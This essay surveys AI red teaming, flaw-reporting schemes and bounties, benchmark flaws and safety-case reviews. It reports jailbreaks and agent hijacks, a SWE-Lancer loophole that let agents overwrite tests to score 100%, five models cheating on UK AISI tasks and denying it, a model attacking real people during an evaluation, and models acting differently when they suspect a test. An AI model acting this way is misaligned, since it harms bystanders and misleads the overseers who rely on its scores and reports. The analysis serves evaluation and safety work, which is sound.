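On the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants responded with many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and that evening the panel stopped paying $50 for them. At those rates, $7,400 would pay for 148 single failures or 14 systematic ones, so paying by the prompt gives people a reason to split one flaw into many reports.

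The small payments still did some good. One security engineer grew frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, and McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 awards. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and he finished with $2,350, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues recommend keeping small rewards but limiting them.

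His progress supports Tao's view that inexperienced critics can be useful when experienced people filter their reports. It also shows how much of the experts' time this can take. The panel effectively ran a help desk, and could consult lawyers and other specialists. It had to decide whether information was harmful when the answer depended on the user's intentions, or on laws and customs that vary between countries. McGregor and colleagues expect a product with a broader audience to attract more varied reports, which would need more kinds of expertise.

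Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel responded by adding to the model card that OLMo was not for legal advice. This might make a careful lawyer safer, but the model itself stayed the same. If a flaw is defined as a departure from what the developer claims about a model, the developer can remove the flaw by claiming less.

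### A common form for reports

Someone who finds a flaw outside such an event may not know where to send it. In 2025, 34 authors from 24 organisations proposed a system modelled on software security. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe its main parts:

- A standard report identifies the system, the time, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For bad outputs, it also gives the frequency with which they appear.
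- Developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules.
- Developers accept and reward reports of safety problems as well as security ones.
- A coordination centre passes each report to every company it may affect, and to the public after a delay.

The failure frequency is especially useful for triage. A developer who reads that a prompt failed in 12 of 40 attempts can judge how many attempts to make before rejecting the report. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre describes the usual alternatives to such a report as an email that vanishes or a public shaming on social media, neither of which ensures a repair.

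A year later the channels were still poorly connected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases, and concluded that AI flaw reporting "is not working at present". Only three systems let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but to identify the AI system, most asked only for the model's name. Developers also need to know the version and whether the person used a website, an app or another company's product. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect them.

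Longpre and colleagues' system, FLARE-AI, has six required questions and up to 30 in all. It produces one report that the sender can pass to dozens of developers, agencies and databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up triage.

Making reports easier to send may create more work for the people who receive them, as it did at curl. If ten developers each spend four hours checking a report, that takes 40 hours. The time is well spent if the flaw is serious and several models share it, but nine developers waste their time if it is trivial and affects only one model. Each recipient has to apply the test *pV* > *c* separately, and *p* is lower for a model if nobody has tried the prompt on it yet.

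### What developers pay for

By late 2026, developers had adopted some of these ideas, mainly for flaws that resemble ordinary software bugs. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty alongside its security bounty. It covers, for example, text from outsiders that hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak the user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though the company sometimes runs private schemes for particular dangers such as biological weapons. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

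The 50% rule makes reports easier to check, but staff can't apply it reliably with only a few attempts. If they try a hijack ten times and require five successes, one that works half the time fails the test 38% of the time, and one that works 30% of the time passes in 15% of tests. The rule also excludes some dangerous flaws. If a hijack works 10% of the time, an attacker who tries it on 1,000 people can expect to succeed against about 100.

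Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* deals with variants by paying only for methods that work across many questions, rather than those that depend on the details of one. It offers up to $35,000 for each new "universal" jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000. Anyone can report a universal jailbreak of this kind through Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form.

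Participants in the paid scheme must sign a confidentiality agreement and need permission to publish jailbreaks, even ones Anthropic has fixed. This keeps dangerous information from spreading, but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a fix worked or whether other companies' models have the same flaw.

Rewards for finding security flaws are also rising. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top bounty to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The company also planned an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Developers still lack a shared centre that passes reports between them, the most ambitious part of the 2025 proposal.

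### What does a clean result show?

Suppose the library picks 300 readers' questions at random, and the chatbot answers them all safely. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

This equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. A chatbot with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 1% the upper bound at 95% confidence. For *n* clean trials, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day, the bounds allow the following numbers of failures:

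| Random trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If the person or program judging the answers recognises only half of the harmful ones, each bound doubles. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that AI judges work well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

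Red teamers don't choose questions at random, however. Feffer and colleagues describe an exercise in which testers with little time kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to produce. Suppose 300 prompts consist of ten methods with 30 wordings each, and the wordings of any one method either all work or all fail. The library then has ten independent trials, not 300. Even if the library had picked the ten methods at random and none had worked, the 95% upper bound on the share of methods that work would be 26%.

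Attackers don't choose at random either. Suppose one question in 10,000 always makes the chatbot reveal private data. A test of 300 random questions will include no such question 97% of the time. But an attacker who finds one can reuse it and share it with others, so the library can learn almost nothing about this risk from the average failure rate.

The random test is still worth running, because most readers are not attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches somebody who didn't try to produce it. A library could estimate that risk from a random sample of ordinary conversations, with the readers' permission. It would learn more about the risk from attackers by recording how much effort failed to produce a break-in, such as 200 hours of work by a skilled team that knew the system. An unclaimed bounty is similar evidence, provided capable people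 tried to win it.

No amount of red teaming can rule out every attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. A test that finds no attacks also applies only to the version tested, with the filters and settings it had at the time.

### Is it security theatre?

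Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues argue that AI red teaming comes close to this when companies or governments present it as an answer to every risk. They examined six exercises, including a public event at DEF CON in 2023 and tests of models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. All six exposed problematic behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold a model. Specific examples of the harmful behaviour were published for only three, and it was often hard to tell whether the developers had dealt with the risks adequately.

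They also reviewed 104 research papers. Sixty-nine covered only harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 covered only harms that nobody would accept, such as leaks of private information. Developers' public responses to the flaws researchers found were mostly muted. In a rare exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT after researchers showed how to make it reveal its training data, but only once they had published their paper, 90 days after telling the company.

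*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that red teaming appeals to companies because it reassures the public, governments and investors, and that firms often advertise new products as red-teamed. A customer learns little from that claim without knowing what the team tested, how hard it tried and what the developer fixed.

The absence of a cancelled release is weaker evidence against red teaming than it seems, because a developer that can repair a flaw has no need to cancel. Feffer and colleagues also found their cases through public reports and news stories, which might not exist for a model that a company quietly abandoned. They acknowledge that companies may do effective work in private. In every case they studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so it is hard to argue that the exercises were only for show.

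Their criticism of what happens after the exercise is more convincing. A company's own red team may hesitate to recommend stopping a release, and an outside team usually has no power to stop one. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and afterwards report the resources used, the results and the repairs. A developer could go further and name the result that would delay a release, so that outsiders could check whether it kept its word.

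### The system around the model

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* raises a different objection, that teams concentrate on the model and neglect the people, software and organisation around it. It proposes red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, a red team for the library would ask whether readers need a chatbot. Later it would ask who can see the conversations, whether staff would notice if the answers got worse, and what happens to the stored data when the library switches the chatbot off.

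At DEF CON, there was a flaw in the connection between two parts of the system. WildGuard could recognise a harmful request, but the organisers had set it to send OLMo an instruction to refuse instead of issuing a refusal itself. Suppose a filter recognises 90% of harmful requests, and the model refuses 80% of the requests it is told to refuse and answers all others. If the filter issues the refusals itself, 10% of harmful requests get an answer. If the model has to issue them, the figure is 10% + 90% × 20%, or 28%. Testing only the filter would give 90% in both cases. The panel discovered the setting while handling reports.

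Microsoft's experience also supports the objection. In one AI service that processed videos, its team found a flaw that had nothing to do with the model. An outdated component could have given an attacker access to internal resources. The developers made an ordinary repair by installing a newer version of the component and isolating it from the network.

Asking one team to examine everything could leave most of the system untested, because testers with vague instructions may drift towards whatever is easiest to break, as Feffer and colleagues found. Organisers can reduce this risk by assigning particular parts and harms to people who understand them. Microsoft's team starts from the harm a product could do in its setting and works back to the ways it might happen. It uses automated tools to test more widely, and people to set priorities and judge difficult cases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*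 acknowledges that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect anyone to finish securing AI systems. Microsoft prepared its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, because a repair can create new risks that only another round will find. The aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Bullwinkel and colleagues considered most models easy to jailbreak in early 2025, but hoped that the attacks of the time would eventually become much less of a threat, as buffer overflows had. Programmers never eliminated these memory errors, which plagued software in the early 2000s, but safer design and several layers of defence greatly reduced the danger.

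## What follows for testing the evaluations themselves?

An evaluation can have flaws, just as the booking program can. Its blue team writes the tasks and the program that grades the answers, and its red team looks for reasons the score might be misleading. Suppose the library's programmer wants an AI model to repair the booking program, and a supplier advertises one that scored 90% on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of grading them. She hopes to conclude that the model will repair most of her bugs.

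### Five links from score to conclusion

The score supports that conclusion only if five things are true:

| Link | Example of a failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks measure the right thing | All the tasks are small, and her bugs are large | The score says little about her bugs |
| The model works at full strength | It has poor tools | Score too low |
| The answers have not leaked into training | It remembers the published repairs | Score too high |
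| The grader is right | A test rejects good repairs or accepts bad ones | Score too low or too high |
| The model behaves as it would in use | It takes more care when it suspects a test | Score too high |

The second link can make a large difference. A model works inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools and shows it the results of its commands. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) studied a benchmark of 500 real repairs from 12 open-source Python projects. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model scored 33% with their scaffold, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different one. The first link also matters, because engineers had estimated that about 90% of the repairs would take less than an hour.

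The five links form a series system. If each holds independently with probability 0.95, all five hold with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Raising one of them to 0.99 increases the joint probability to only 0.81. These figures give the chance that the reasoning is sound. If the reasoning fails, the model may still be good at repairs, but the programmer would have no grounds for thinking so.

Whether a failure in an evaluation matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Poor tools can only lower a score, so they threaten a developer's claim that a model can't break into a company's network, but not a claim that a model can repair bugs. Leaked answers can raise a score, so they threaten the second kind of claim and not the first. A red team should therefore start with the conclusion and attack the links whose failure would overturn it.

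### Item flaws and structural flaws

An *item flaw*, such as a wrong answer in the key, affects a single task. If 25 of 500 tasks are broken, each can change the number of passes by at most one, so together they can shift a score by at most 5 points. A model that scored 80% would get between 75% and 85% if they were all repaired. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a real bound of this kind in *SWE-bench Verified*. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. This could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and it would have changed one model's published result by 0.1 points.

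Findings of broken tasks are additive, as Tao suggested. On a 500-task benchmark, each one can change a model's score by up to 0.2 percentage points, regardless of what else the critics have found, so 25 broken tasks can change it by up to five points. That hardly matters when models score 40%, but when the best model scores 95%, those 25 tasks could explain all its remaining failures.

A *structural flaw* affects many tasks through something they share and can invalidate the whole result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found one in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Its tests were in a password-protected archive on the same computer as the AI agent. An agent could list and overwrite the archive's contents without the password, so it could replace every test with one that always passes and score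 100% without doing any of the jobs.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested them on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit it when asked, so evaluators have to check the record of what a model did.

Triage should treat the two kinds of flaw differently:

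| | Item flaw | Structural flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | An expert's judgement of the task | One working demonstration |
| Largest effect | Broken tasks as a share of all tasks | Possibly the whole score |
| When to check | In batches | At once |
| What to do with the score meanwhile | Publish it with the bound | Withhold it |
| Repair | Correct or drop the task | Close the loophole and run the models again |

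The blue team can estimate the effect of item flaws from a random sample. If experts check 50 tasks and find five broken, the share of broken tasks in the whole benchmark is probably between 3% and 22%. If an error of 22 points wouldn't change anybody's decision, experts can check the other tasks later. Sampling tasks doesn't help with a loophole like SWE-Lancer's, because every task may look correct. Demonstrating the loophole doesn't prove that any model has used it, but the team may be able to tell from saved logs which ones did.

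Several reports about individual test items may have one structural cause. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked because websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. Fixing the 13 tasks one at a time would help only until the websites changed again, whereas using a frozen copy of each website would remove the cause.

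### Cheap attacks on a benchmark

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for such problems, based on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

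Some of the most revealing attacks on an evaluation need no intelligence. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The grader counts an unchanged database as success on these tasks, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. Running the do-nothing agent before publication can reveal this flaw in minutes.

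Suspiciously good results can also be a sign that an evaluation is flawed. Zhu and colleagues helped revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In trial runs, agents kept succeeding at one attack that required a website to contact a forbidden server. The agents were contacting the server themselves, and blocking them from doing so cut their success rate by 10%. For another attack, the grader only checked whether the command SLEEP appeared in the database's log, not whether the database had carried it out. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, which overstated performance by 32.5%.

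### Two audits of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already vetted the benchmark that Brand and Denain studied. In 2024, it had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and kept 500. Each task gives the model a description of a bug and the project's code. Hidden tests taken from the project's own fix then grade the model's fix.

Brand and Denain looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They estimated that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

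OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one test rejected any repair that didn't include a function named "get_annotation". In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

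The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, well above the earlier estimate, even though OpenAI's audit left out the other 362 tasks. The two audits chose and judged tasks differently, and OpenAI had more people looking at each task.

Both audits concentrated on tasks that models had failed, where an auditor is likely to find tests that are too strict rather than the lenient ones that let models pass. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review repairs that the automatic grader had accepted. The maintainers came from three projects that supply 95 of the 500 tasks, and they would have rejected many of the repairs. Maintainers may reject code for its style as well as for errors, so not every rejection means that the grader was wrong.

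OpenAI also looked for leaked answers by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. For the strongest cases, an AI judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce parts of the original repairs or descriptions word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number, and it included the line numbers of the repair.

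The leak made the item flaws worse. When a test requires a name that the task doesn't mention, a model that remembers the published answer passes where one that solves the problem in its own way fails. By 1 September 2026, the best score in Vals AI's runs of *SWE-bench Verified* was 97%, or 485 of 500 tasks. If OpenAI's count of 82 broken tasks is right, and Vals AI used the same tests, the model passed at least 67 of them. It may have guessed the projects' habits or remembered the original repairs, and we can't tell which from the score. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

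### Replacing one benchmark with another

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken. The filter's precision was therefore 70% by the researcher's count and 87% by the engineers' count. Its detection rate is unknown because only flagged tasks got the closer reviews.

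The largest disagreement was over tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the review with AI agents. SWE-Bench Pro also had a structural flaw. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history and cutting off network access.

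Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret prevents some leaks, but it also means fewer people can find errors in them. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private, had 350 problems, all written and vetted by experts. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier. In one case the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers. In the other, the problem itself was wrong, so the saved answers were useless and every model that had scored above 10% on the tier had to answer the corrected version.

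In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then examined the dataset. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together these make up 42% of the original 350, so the later work must have found errors that the first announcement didn't include.

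If every error had made the right answer count as wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the old version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose after the corrections but that the ranking of models stayed similar. A wrong answer key lowers the score of every model that solves the problem, so it can badly distort the scores while barely changing the ranking. The old benchmark was therefore more reliable for choosing between two models than for judging how close AI was to expert mathematicians.

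In the FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro audits, AI criticised experts' work and its reports went to other experts, as Tao had recommended. OpenAI thinks better models have made it much easier to find flaws in evaluations.

### When a model suspects a test

The fifth link is harder to audit because the tasks and the grader may both be correct. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, judging by the institute's tests of unreleased models.

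A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it suspects and in 5% of those it doesn't. If it suspects 95% of the tests, its average is 1.2%, but its rate in ordinary use could be close to 5%. Evaluators therefore need to report the two rates separately. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's published account of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model doesn't do this. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during behavioural tests and, in 43% of the records, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

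Bad behaviour is still informative when a model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they rely on (a supply-chain attack). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

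### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Evaluations supply some of the evidence, so their flaws carry over into the argument, which also adds links that can fail.

Suppose the library argues that its chatbot is safe to launch for three reasons: it can't reach readers' records, testers would have found any other serious danger, and staff would notice new problems in time. A critic then shows that the chatbot can reach the records through the library's search tool. If the conclusion needs all three premises, even perfect evidence for the other two can't support it. Until the library answers the objection, the argument gives no reason to believe that the chatbot is safe, though the objection doesn't prove that it will do harm. Even without a known objection, an argument that needs eight independent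 premises, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 66% chance of being sound.

Independent lines of argument help in the same way as successive barriers. For example, the library could encrypt the records so that the chatbot can't read them even if it reaches them. A critic would then have to defeat the encryption as well.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has both structures. It makes eight main claims about the danger that the company's models might act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment of this kind is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It has four lines of support: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how the company trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Claim 6 is that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be somewhat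 likely to prevent a catastrophe.

An objection to one of the four lines of argument leaves the other three, and a critic who refutes all of Claim 3 still has to answer Claim 6. But the lines can share a weakness. If models behave well whenever they recognise a test, the current tests are less convincing, and so is past experience that relied on similar tests. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Claim 7, that the company has considered the right threats, is more vulnerable, because the other claims may not cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

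### How METR reviewed a safety argument

A review is most useful when it judges the quality of the argument separately from the truth of its conclusion. METR (2026) did this in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey about how people used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was a very low risk of that model, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

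METR first summarised the argument, then grouped its objections under analytical rigour, adequacy of information and recommendations for reducing risk. Three of them show why reviewers should record what each objection attacks and what would answer it:

| Objection | What it attacks | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing survey response as a negative one | One figure in the summary | A correction |
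| The survey was too small, with unsuitable framing and coarse questions | The survey's value as evidence | A better survey or other evidence |
| AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it | The scope of the argument | An argument that covers this case |

The first objection resembles an item flaw, though one response can matter in a small survey. The other two are structural. The third would stand even if every figure in the survey were correct, because the argument could still omit a route to catastrophe.

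METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, but would probably have disagreed without other evidence. Since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and there had been no public reports of it doing so. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned changes, so readers could see which objections had led to revisions.

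Reviewers also have to say what they could see and what they could publish. When METR (2026) reviewed another report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, it received answers to more than two dozen questions and read the unredacted text. It judged the redactions by their scope, their materiality, the reasons given for them, and the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's.

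Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still mislead readers who see only the published reviews. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and suppressed the three most critical, readers would see seven that seemed to agree.

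METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which drew on extensive private data to assess that section of the August report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
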